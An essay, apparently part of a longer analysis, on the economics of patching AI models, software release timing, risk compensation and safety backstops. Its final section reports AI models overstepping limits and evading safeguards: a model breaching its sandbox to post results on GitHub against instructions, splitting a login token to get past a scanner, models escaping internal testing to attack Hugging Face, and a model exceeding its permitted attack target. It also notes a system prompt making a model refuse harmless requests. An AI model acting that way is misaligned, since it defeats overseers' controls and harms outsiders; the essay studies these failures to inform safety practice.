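Here the developer takes too little care, but the patch still lowers the total cost, which would be 5.61 without it. Users also benefit, because the harm they expect to bear falls from 3 units to 1.5. In this model, a patch that the developer judges correctly and finds worth making never raises the total cost, however small the developer's share of the harm. If that share is s, flaws cost an expected 1/s without a patch. With one, harm and repair together cost less than that, and the developer also spends less on care.

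That conclusion depends on the smooth formula for care, and it can fail when care is all-or-nothing. Suppose a single test costs 2.5 and always catches a flaw that is otherwise certain. Without a patch, the developer's quarter of the harm is 5, so it runs the test. With a patch, skipping the test costs the developer only 2 (1 for the repair and 1 for its share of the harm), so it skips the test, and the total cost rises from 2.5 to 5. Users would have been better off if patching had been impossible, although once the flaw is out they want the patch as soon as possible. This is the closest that patching one's own product comes to a true soft budget constraint, and it resembles the Dewatripont–Maskin variant in which effort decides how long a project takes.

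### Overconfidence in the patch

A developer may be wrong about how well a patch will work. Suppose an unpatched flaw does one unit of harm a day for 20 days. A patch that reaches everyone on day 4 limits the total harm to 4 units. If the patch instead spreads evenly among users over the remaining 16 days, it prevents only half of the later harm, and the total is 12. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models a lab's decision to delay a release, assumes that patches spread at a steady rate like this. A company that hosts its own model can update everyone at once, so its error is more likely to be about how soon it will notice the flaw, or about a patch that protects only some users, as Anthropic's system prompts do.

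When a developer bears a quarter of the harm and expects harm of 4 but the actual harm is 12, the option to patch raises the total cost from 5.61 to 7.19. Users' expected harm rises from 3 to 4.5, and the developer's own cost rises slightly, from 2.61 to 2.69.

The developer's mistake about the harm matters more than the slow patch. If the developer had known that the harm would be 12, it would have cut the chance of a flaw to 25%, and the total cost would have been 4.64. Making it bear all the harm without correcting its belief would bring the total to 4.21, and doing both would bring it to 3.56. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly find that taxes on harm fall short of the best outcome when developers are too optimistic and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. They assume this optimism, though, so the paper is not evidence that real developers are too optimistic.

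Early patches can lead a developer to underestimate how long the rest will take. The position paper *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026) models a system with M errors, one of which comes up at random at each step. Once r of them have been fixed, the developer's chance of fixing a new one at the next step is (M − r)/M times its success rate. By this formula, with 100 errors and a success rate of 50%, the first 50 fixes take about 138 steps on average and the other 50 take about 900.

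Trout adds that the company that releases powerful systems fastest may be the one that most underestimates the risk, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Companies soon correct their estimates of faults that turn up daily, but they get little practice with rare disasters, so I expect overconfidence about those to last longest.

### Threats that nobody will carry out

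A developer's leaders, a large customer or a regulator could restore care by threatening to withdraw a faulty product. If withdrawal cost the developer 3 more than a patch, a developer that bears a quarter of the harm would expect to lose 5 from a flaw instead of 2. It would then cut the chance of a flaw from 50% to 20%, the efficient level.

Whether the developer believes the threat of withdrawal depends on whether people would still want to carry it out after a flaw appears. If users would lose 10 without the product, while repair and harm would total 5 with a patch, hardly anyone will want to withdraw it. The developer can work this out before release and go back to spending 0.69. The threat may be credible early on, when few people depend on the product, but it weakens as the product succeeds.

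The company is usually even less willing to withdraw a model. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which proposes how frontier developers should respond to incidents, warns that because restricting access to a model is costly, developers may set too high a bar for doing it or build too little of the infrastructure it requires. Of the four effects, this one is closest to the bank's broken promise, because the threat of withdrawal would work if someone could be held to it.

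### Evidence that would separate the effects

Counting flaws isn't enough to distinguish a developer that has a good patch from one that bears only part of the harm. In the model, a developer that bears all the harm and has a good patch spends 1.61 on care and releases a flaw 20% of the time. A developer that has no patch and bears a quarter of the harm spends the same amount and releases a flaw just as often. The total cost is 2.61 in the first case and 5.61 in the second.

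Knowing which faults got through would be more useful. If developers are efficiently substituting patches for testing before release, most faults that reach users should be ones that were expensive to find beforehand and cheap to repair. If developers take less care because the harm falls on others, their care should depend on who gets hurt. A company might test features for business customers with compensation clauses more thoroughly than similar features for the public, even though it could patch both equally fast.

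The best evidence of overconfidence would be a company's internal forecasts of how quickly it would notice and repair faults, compared with what happened. An overconfident company should also take more care after learning that faults do more harm than it expected. In the model, a developer that learns that the harm is 12 and not 4 halves its rate of flaws, even if it bears only a quarter of the harm. If a company has made several slow repairs and still tests no more than before, the reason is probably that others bear the harm, rather than overconfidence.

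A company's threat to withdraw a product would prove empty if the product met the company's written conditions for withdrawal and the company kept it available. The company might also test less as more people came to depend on the product.

Companies may also test less because they are racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes a result by Armstrong and colleagues that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In the release model, racing raises the cost of care, since a rival may launch during any week of testing. If a unit of care cost 2 instead of 1, the chance of a flaw would double in every row of the table, with or without a patch. The option to patch reduces care only for flaws that a patch can fix, so a developer that neglects permanent and fixable flaws to the same degree is probably racing. The two explanations can overlap,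 however, since companies race partly because others share the risk.

Outsiders will struggle to get most of the evidence about how much care a company takes before release. *Real Option AI* (2025) models a company that chooses between cheap, reversible patches and costlier overhauls, and that also controls when it publishes performance and safety results. The theory predicts that the company will publish less just before a major release. If that is right, anyone who judges care by published tests will have the least evidence at that point.

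## What software economics says about selling first and fixing later

For decades, software companies have sold faulty programs and fixed them later, and economists have modelled why. In the release model, the developer decides only how much care to take. The software models also include the company's choice of when to launch and the number of customers it expects, which affects the best launch date.

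### Why a large market favours an early launch

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, model a company that can launch a buggy program early and pay to fix it later. Patching costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, because the company writes the patch once and each extra copy costs almost nothing. The benefit of launching early grows with the number of customers, so in a larger market the company launches earlier, with more bugs, and relies on patching.

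Physical goods are different because the maker has to repair each one separately. If a washing machine has a faulty door, selling twice as many machines doubles both the benefit of launching early and the cost of replacing the doors. Arora and colleagues find that market size has no effect on the quality of such goods. At comparable costs, a software monopolist launches with more bugs than a monopolist that sells physical goods, but it invests more in support afterwards.

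Suppose a program has a million potential users. If the company tests it for another six months before launching, users will value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $50. If the company launches now and patches later, the extra months of use more than make up for the bugs, and each user values the program 12% more, up to $56. The patches cost $2 million and copies cost nothing.

A monopolist earns most by charging half of what the keenest user would pay, and half the potential users buy at that price. With one million potential users, waiting to launch brings in $25 from each of 500,000 buyers, or $12.5 million. Launching now brings in $28 from each, or $14 million. That extra $1.5 million is less than the patches would cost, so the company waits. With two million potential users, the extra revenue would be $3 million, which would cover the patches. The company would then launch now,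 even though the program and the cost of fixing it would be the same.

In a working-paper version of the study, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) also show that patching and early launch reinforce each other. A company that invests more in its ability to patch can enter the market sooner. For AI developers, this implies that better tools for correcting models will probably lead to earlier releases, even if nobody becomes careless.

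### Why a monopolist waits too long

Arora and colleagues find that a monopolist launches software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The reason is again the size of the market. A monopolist's price keeps out people who would have benefited from the program, which leaves fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of patching.

In the example with a million potential users, free copies for everyone would be worth $25 million if the program launched late and $28 million if it launched early. The extra $3 million exceeds the cost of the patches, so launching early is better for society. It would be worthwhile even if only the monopolist's 500,000 customers got the program. Launching early would then add $2.25 million in value for the customers and the company combined, but the company can collect only $1.5 million of that through its price.

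In the 2003 version, Arora and colleagues add a competing company and find that the company whose product offers customers more value always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at launch, but customers can use it sooner and get better support. Since the monopolist waits too long, launching somewhat earlier is an improvement, though a company under pressure could also launch too early. A race between AI developers therefore doesn't by itself show that they are releasing too soon.

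All of this assumes that customers know roughly how buggy the program is and pay less if it is buggier, and that the bugs hurt nobody else. Both assumptions are more doubtful for AI than for, say, a spreadsheet program.

### When the vendor runs the software

The software in these examples runs on customers' own computers. In *Patching the Cloud*, Choudhary and Zhang (2015) ask what changes when the vendor runs it for them, as most AI developers do with their chatbots. They assume that a vendor bears a larger share of the costs of defects when it hosts the software than when customers run it themselves. In either case, the vendor chooses when to launch and what proportion of the defects to fix.

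They find that the hosting vendor launches earlier and with more defects, then patches a smaller proportion of them. It also earns more, despite its higher defect costs. The extra defects are surprising because in the release model, a developer that bore more of the harm took more care. But that developer gained nothing by launching sooner. The hosting vendor probably launches early because customers who bear fewer of the defect costs will pay more for the software, which makes each month of delay more expensive. It is less clear why the vendor also fixes a smaller share of the defects.

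Choudhary and Zhang find that a hosting vendor leaves more defects after patching than a traditional vendor does, but may still leave fewer than would be efficient. More defects are therefore not necessarily worse for society.

Hosting a chatbot doesn't shift costs to the vendor in quite the way the economic model assumes. If a server fails, the company that runs it has to deal with the failure. But if a chatbot gives someone bad advice about their medication, that person bears the harm wherever the chatbot runs. An AI developer can therefore repair its product as easily as a hosting vendor can without bearing a larger share of the costs. Both vendors in the economic model can also patch, so comparing them doesn't show how much more care either would take if patching were impossible.

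### Customers as testers

Patching also lets companies learn from customers' bug reports. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, model a company that tests its program until launch and then relies on users to find the remaining bugs. The rate of discovery is proportional to the number of bugs still hidden. After launch, it also depends on the number of users, the share who send reports, and how much each person's use contributes.

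Suppose that testers find hidden bugs at a rate of 10% a month. After launch, a million people use the program and half of them send reports. If each person who reports adds a millionth to the monthly rate, users find bugs at a rate of 50% a month. Six more months of testing would leave 55% of the bugs hidden, while six months of use would leave about 5%.

Microsoft has used such reports extensively. August and Niculescu quote a 2002 memo in which its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, told customers that automatic error reports had let the company address 29% of Windows XP errors with the first service pack. Testers often can't reproduce these errors because the cause is a customer's particular combination of machine, files and other programs, which is a good reason to launch before the program is perfect.

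But launching early can also hurt the company. August and Niculescu assume that it loses goodwill in proportion to the number of bugs multiplied by the number of users, so a bug it finds while it has few customers does less damage than one that survives until it has many. They also find that more bug reports can sometimes make a later launch better. For example, if handling reports is expensive compared with losing goodwill, a company with a less disciplined development process should launch later when new features lead users to report more bugs in each part of the program.

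### What happens in practice

*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* compares versions of the Firefox browser from 2010 and 2011, when Mozilla moved to shorter release cycles that left less time for testing. Users did not encounter significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after people started using it.

This is mildly reassuring about shorter testing, but it is a before-and-after comparison of one program, so anything else that changed at Mozilla during those two years could have affected the result. Each version probably also contained fewer changes, and so fewer new bugs. Mozilla could already patch Firefox under the old schedule, so the comparison concerns the length of testing rather than the ability to patch.

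Bugs that escape testing may be harder to fix than the ones testers catch. *An industrial study on the differences between pre-release and post-release bugs* examined 37 projects at the bank BGL BNP Paribas and found that bugs that surfaced after release were more complex, often requiring developers to change several files in different programming languages. About 82% of the fixes involved adding code, because the developers had left something out. These omissions resemble gaps in an AI system's specification. The findings also suggest that a company will underestimate the cost of patching if it bases its estimate on the bugs it caught in testing.

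Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied security flaws that several vendors had in common. They found evidence that the number of other vendors sharing a flaw affects how quickly a vendor patches it, whether those others are rivals in the same market or companies in other markets. Companies in other markets may matter because a patch from any of them can alert attackers to the flaw. Researchers could study jailbreaks that work on several companies' chatbots in the same way.

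Even a prompt patch helps only once it is installed. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024), in *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements*, used the Internet Archive's records of websites to track which versions of the Apache web server more than 150,000 American organisations ran between 2000 and 2018. Apache and its updates are free, but nearly 76% of the organisations waited at least six months to install updates for severe security flaws. Busy websites, which had more to lose from an attack, were more likely to have flaws. Volunteers and a non-profit foundation develop Apache, so this is evidence about customers, not about how much care a profit-seeking vendor takes.

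An AI developer that hosts its own model avoids this delay, which makes its patches more valuable and gives it more reason to launch early. With open weights, many people who run copies may update as slowly as the Apache users did.

### From software bugs to faults in a model's behaviour

Retraining fits the assumption of a fixed repair cost well, because the developer pays for it once and every user of the hosted model benefits. Quicker corrections fit less well because their costs grow with use. A filter has to check every conversation, and a longer system prompt gives the model more text to process each time. Retraining therefore becomes more attractive by comparison as use grows, if the developer can wait for it.

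Patching a model can also change behaviour that was fine. Ordinary software patches do this too, but a programmer can usually see which lines changed and test whatever depends on them. Retraining adjusts numbers that the model uses for every topic. Even a system prompt can have side effects. Claude Fable 5's, for example, made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Such side effects reach every user of a hosted model at once, so the total harm grows with the market while the cost of writing the patch does not. In the pricing example, the monopolist launches early once the program has more than about 1.33 million potential users. If side effects halved the benefit of launching early and patching, from $6 to $3 for the keenest user, that threshold would double. August and Niculescu assume a fixed number of bugs for testers and users to find, but repairs to a model can also introduce new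 faults. If every second repair did so, removing 100 faults would take 200 repairs.

The models of customer reporting may be the hardest to apply. When a program crashes, it can send a report automatically. When a chatbot flatters someone or gives them subtly wrong advice, the software is working normally and the user may be pleased. If only one user in a thousand reported such a fault, and the other numbers in the testing example stayed the same, more than 99% of these faults would still be hidden after six months. Users would find them faster than the company's testers only if more than 10% sent reports.

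A developer that hosts its model can search conversations for problems, which a company selling software on discs could not do. This should help a great deal with faults the developer knows to look for, but less when people disagree about whether an answer is a fault.

A bigger market also gives hackers more reason to look for flaws, which Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) model as a negative network effect. A popular chatbot probably attracts more people trying to get past its filters for the same reason. Having more users lowers a company's repair cost per user, but it also makes someone likely to exploit unfixed flaws sooner.

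Finally, the pricing example leaves out harm to people who never bought the program. In the case with two million potential users, the monopolist gains $3 million in revenue by launching early and pays $2 million for patches. Together, the company and its million customers are $2.5 million better off. If each copy in use did $3 of harm to outsiders before the patch, the early launch would leave society $0.5 million worse off, but the company would still launch early because it would make an extra $1 million.

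## Risk compensation and AI safety backstops

A patch corrects a fault after someone has found it. A backstop is a safeguard meant to catch failures that earlier safeguards missed, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a team that monitors conversations for problems. Backstops can also lead people to be less careful because caution seems less necessary, an effect economists call risk compensation. Most of the evidence on it concerns cars.

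### Peltzman's argument about car safety

In the 1960s the US government began to require safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. But the economist Sam Peltzman pointed out in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that those studies assumed people would drive the same way in a safer car.

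In Peltzman's theory, which Vrolix (2006) reviews in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, drivers balance safety against "driving intensity", a term that covers speed, thrills and recklessness. A device that makes crashes less deadly reduces the risk added by each extra bit of speed, so under this theory drivers will usually choose to drive more intensely.

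Suppose a device halves a driver's risk of death at any given driving intensity, and the risk to pedestrians rises in proportion to intensity. Before the device is introduced, intensity and both risks equal 1.

| Offset | Driving intensity | Driver's risk | Pedestrians' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Partial | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Full | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| More than full | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

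Even with a full offset, the driver benefits from the device by arriving sooner. Pedestrians get no benefit and face twice the risk.

Peltzman's theory doesn't predict how large the offset will be. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it, so the offset is almost complete in the long run. The usual example is Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while the roads felt dangerous, then returned to their old levels within about a year. This shows that drivers respond to danger they can feel. It is weaker evidence for a fixed target, because the switch became less dangerous as people got used to it.

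Peltzman measured the offset using American data from 1947 to 1972. He estimated how the death rate had depended on factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers before the car safety rules, then used those estimates to project what it would have been without them. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection. He concluded that the offset was "virtually complete", and that the rules had saved some car occupants at the cost of more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. But if the projection was too low, the rules could have saved many lives and still appeared to save none.

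### Later tests

*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) objected to the fatality rates and proxy measures Peltzman used. After correcting them, Robertson found that the safety rules had reduced deaths and had no effect on pedestrians. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham's 1984 study, reviewed by Vrolix, found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said that his critics accept the theory but argue about the size of the effect.

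Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test. A belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if pedestrian deaths rise because of a belt law, drivers have probably become less careful. Some early studies found such a rise. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. Evans and Graham studied all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987 and estimated that belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, they found 8.7% more pedestrian deaths and 14.3% more cyclist deaths.

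Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had better data, including rates of seat belt use in each state from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths makes belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav therefore used the laws, which states passed at different times, to isolate changes in belt use unrelated to danger. Greater belt use reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people.

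They also estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's figure of 5,536. Part of the gap could come from risk compensation that harms only the people in the car, which would not show up in pedestrian deaths. The last people to buckle up may also differ from everyone else, and the official figure may have been too high.

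The most thorough recent test supports Cohen and Einav. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended their data to 2019 and used newer methods that allow a law's effect to differ between states and over time. Laws that let police stop a driver just for being unbelted cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. Most of the estimates for pedestrians and cyclists were close to zero, but when they gave more weight to populous states, three of their four estimates showed more deaths in these groups where a state had tightened an existing law.

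Other devices have produced larger offsets. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, cite their earlier finding with Fred Mannering that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes. They also explain that crash tests, in which belts cut the risk of a fatal accident by 45%, can't capture drivers' choices, such as whether to drive in a snowstorm. To cancel a 45% reduction completely, though, drivers would need to have about 82% more crashes of the same severity, which is a large increase to expect from wearing a belt.

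### When people compensate

Vrolix collects several researchers' conditions for risk compensation. James Hedlund, a road-safety researcher, argued that people compensate only if they notice the protection, feel its effect, have a reason to change their behaviour and are free to do so. Rune Elvik, also a road-safety researcher, suggested that measures that prevent accidents lead to more compensation than measures that reduce injuries. A driver feels antilock brakes working, for example, but gets no such feedback from an airbag. Elvik also expected more compensation when the protection is large and when people gain more from changing their behaviour.

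That gain is bigger when others bear the extra risk, as pedestrians do when a driver speeds. Stock-car drivers had a strong motive to go faster. A compulsory head and neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries in the sport, but accidents per race rose, according to a study quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023).

People can also compensate for risk without calculating it. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in laboratory tasks, though the helmets couldn't protect them from anything in those tasks. If just being reminded of safety has this effect, labeling an AI system as guarded might too.

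Risk compensation is real but usually partial, and for seat-belt laws it is too small to detect reliably. The finding in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation is at best partial* (2023) is typical of this research.

### Developers with filters and monitoring

AI developers meet most of these conditions. They know what their filters do, they can choose how much to test, and they gain a lot from launching sooner. Researchers have modelled how developers might respond to better safeguards but don't seem to have measured how they actually respond.

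In a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, described in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, competing companies trade off safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company make its system safer at the same performance, or more capable at the same risk. Competition pushes companies to choose more capability, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. But a company already at the highest performance it can practically achieve cannot make that trade, so any safety improvement lowers its risk. Small safety advances may therefore help more with reckless companies than with fairly careful ones. An advance can even raise total risk in the model, though only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice.

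Competition can make people reckless even when no safeguard has been added. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe over safe development. A company that tests less after installing a filter may therefore be reacting to a rival rather than to the filter.

A backstop can also hide how badly a model behaves. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which Llama 3.1, a language model working as an agent, attempted violations 82% of the time under one kind of pressure but completed them only 41% of the time, because outside checks blocked the rest. Counting only completed violations would halve the model's apparent violation rate. One could argue that the lower rate would reassure developers and lead them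 to train less, but the tests measured only the model's behaviour.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) makes a similar argument about multi-agent AI systems that can undo their mistakes. Each step has a matching step that reverses it, so designers can let the agents guess and fail more often. The developer gains speed, while others pay for the extra computing and bear the risk to the whole system. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

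### Companies that rely on a supplier's safeguards

A company that puts a supplier's model into its own product can easily assume that the supplier has taken care of safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from the history of car safety, warns that operators may use safety technology to take more risk, and argues for judging the whole system in which a model works. Nobody seems to have tested whether companies check less when their supplier has better safeguards.

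The system prompt that makes Claude Fable 5 much safer in conversations about self-harm applies only in Anthropic's own app. A company could try the model there, decide that it is safe, and build its own product without writing similar instructions, taking less care because of a protection that its customers won't get.

Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg in which safety falls when people's sense of safety grows by more than their actual safety. People have to relax their precautions a lot to cancel out real protection, but any relaxation makes things worse if the protection is missing. Mistaken beliefs about a supplier's safeguards are therefore probably the easiest way for the offset from risk compensation to exceed 100%.

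### Users who stop checking

Recent experiments exist for only one of the three groups, users. They mostly test how much people rely on AI and do not compare guarded with unguarded systems.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closest. It compares tools that give people supporting information while they judge whether an AI's answer is true. Some of the tools helped, but when a language model provided the support, people accepted more answers and were worse at spotting errors.

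In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 difficult questions with or without seeing a model's top two answers. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance. It is a mild sign, since even when the model was wrong, people did no worse with its answers than without them.

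*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for reviewing research how far they would trust its output without any human checking. Twenty-two gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and respondents who expected to save more time tended to be more trusting. People said this after a short trial and might check more, or less, when their own work was at stake. The system requires a person to approve the output at certain points, but the paper warns that someone who clicks through these approvals gives only "the appearance of oversight without its substance".

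*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people relied on AI more when its output was harder to check, as Peltzman's theory would predict. Explanations could also increase reliance whether or not the AI was right.

In a direct test, researchers would give all participants the same system with the same errors, tell half of them that a filter screens its answers, and count how often each group checks the answers. Varying how well the filter works would then show how much of its benefit people lose by checking less.

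### Why the remedies differ from those for a soft budget constraint

A driver who speeds up because of a seat belt is responding only to a lower risk of injury and isn't expecting anyone to rescue them. The belt works as its maker said it would, and nobody wishes they had promised beforehand to disable it. In the Dewatripont–Maskin model, by contrast, the bank would like to refuse the second loan but can't make anyone believe that it will.

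A credible promise to withhold a bailout can discourage a bank from taking excessive risks, but withholding protection would not solve risk compensation among drivers. An AI developer would have to promise to switch off its filter whenever the model misbehaves, which would hurt users and help nobody. Risk compensation can instead be addressed by penalising careless behaviour, rewarding safe results or controlling the behaviour directly, as speed limits do. Hedlund expected that drivers would not compensate if their behaviour was tightly controlled.

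Wilde favoured rewards, and pointed to two American mines that paid workers for avoiding accidents. Over periods of 11 and 12 years, days lost to accidents fell to about 11% of their earlier level in one mine and 2% in the other, and each dollar spent saved at least $13. Some of the fall could have come from workers failing to report injuries, which is a risk in any scheme that pays for good numbers.

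An AI company could require a model to pass certain tests with its filters switched off, much as Anthropic runs some self-harm tests without the system prompt. It could also record blocked violations, as aviation records near misses. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes lowering an agent's reputation score each time its mistake has to be undone. Users could give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which reduces overreliance in experiments but takes more effort.

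Risk compensation and a soft budget constraint can occur together. A product team may test too little both because it has a good filter and because it expects its leaders to fund any repair. If the team tests more once its leaders can credibly refuse to fund repairs, the soft budget constraint was at least part of the cause. If it doesn't, the filter or the hurry to launch is a likelier explanation.

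### Does this condemn every safeguard?

People have used risk compensation to argue against safeguards that work. *Give PrEP a chance*, on medicine that people take to prevent HIV, argues for abandoning the concept and dismisses Peltzman's original results as erroneous. But a safeguard still has a net benefit when riskier behavior offsets only part of its gains. Cohen and Einav put annual American road deaths at roughly 35,000 among car occupants and 5,000 among others. If seat-belt laws cut occupant deaths by 8%, they would save 2,800 lives a year. If Evans and Graham's worst estimate, a 14.3% increase for cyclists, applied to everyone outside cars, about 715 more people would die. The laws would still be well worth having, though the additional deaths would be among people the belts don't protect.

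The same arithmetic applies to checking an AI's work. If users stop checking once a filter is added, fewer errors get through only if the filter catches more than they did. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and a careful user catches half of them, so 5 errors get through. If the user then stops checking, a filter that removes 6 of the 10 errors leaves 4, but a filter that removes only 4 leaves 6, which is worse than having no filter.

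Backstops can also fail, leaving the extra risk without the protection. Suppose a developer would have trained Llama 3.1 down to a 60% violation rate without outside checks, but with them stopped training when the model still attempted violations 82% of the time. Violations then succeed 41% of the time when the checks work and 82% of the time when they fail. The checks would have to be down about 46% of the time before the average was worse than 60%, so the developer is right to install them. The 41% rate would still be the wrong basis for estimating how much harm could occur on a day when the checks fail.

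## Testing before release and learning from use at AI companies

OpenAI initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. It now argues for releasing models gradually, because "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that transform the world, so it treated each early system with more caution than its abilities seemed to need. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

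### What OpenAI learned from a limited release

The best recent example is a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong when the company let some of its staff use the model under monitoring. OpenAI had told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token in two and put the halves back together when it needed them.

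OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour. Earlier models gave up when they hit such a barrier, so people writing tests for them had little reason to check what a model would do after an hour of trying.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the old sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that developers must pair testing with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

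This is strong evidence for limited, monitored use, but weaker evidence for early public release, because OpenAI found these faults before any customer had the model.

### Conditions for learning from use

Learning from use makes a system safer only if the developer notices the system's faults, the faults do little harm before the developer fixes them, and the lessons carry over to the next release.

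A developer can change a hosted model within hours, but only once it knows that something is wrong, and users have no reason to complain about a filter that isn't running. Anthropic's filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons did not run on chats with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

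Even a limited release can harm outsiders. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen its method and went on to set records with it. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI could not take the information back. In a more serious case, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on July 16, 2026, that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping internal testing, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

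Small releases let AI companies learn at little risk while models are weak, but this may be changing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. They are expressing fears rather than reporting measurements, but if they are right, companies will risk more harm each time they learn from use.

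OpenAI did apply a lesson from the Hugging Face attack to its next flagship model. The company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This result fits the case for learning from use. But a perfect score on a test modelled on one incident is weak evidence about other kinds of incident, and lessons can be lost, as happened later that month with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had got worse at asking permission.

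### From finished model to public release

Companies differ, but OpenAI has described a fairly typical sequence. It starts with offline tests, in which the company runs a finished model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding. These tests are easy to repeat and good at showing that a known fault has got worse, but they can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to write a question about. In early 2025, OpenAI could block a launch over poor results on tests for direct harm by malicious users, but it used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. After the ChatGPT update of April 2025, it promised to let those faults block launches too.

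Simulations extend these tests to longer interactions. Anthropic's automated audit puts a model through roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says it has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and concedes that the testing still has limits. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour by simulating the model's use on internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool. This comes closer to real use without exposing anyone to the new model, but OpenAI's staff probably ask for different things than the public does.

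Next, experts inside the company talk to the model at length, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". These sessions can pick up an odd tone that no score measures, but they depend on what the experts happen to look for, and vague unease is easy to overrule when the scores are good. They stop a launch only if the people in charge take them seriously, as OpenAI said it would do more often after April 2025.

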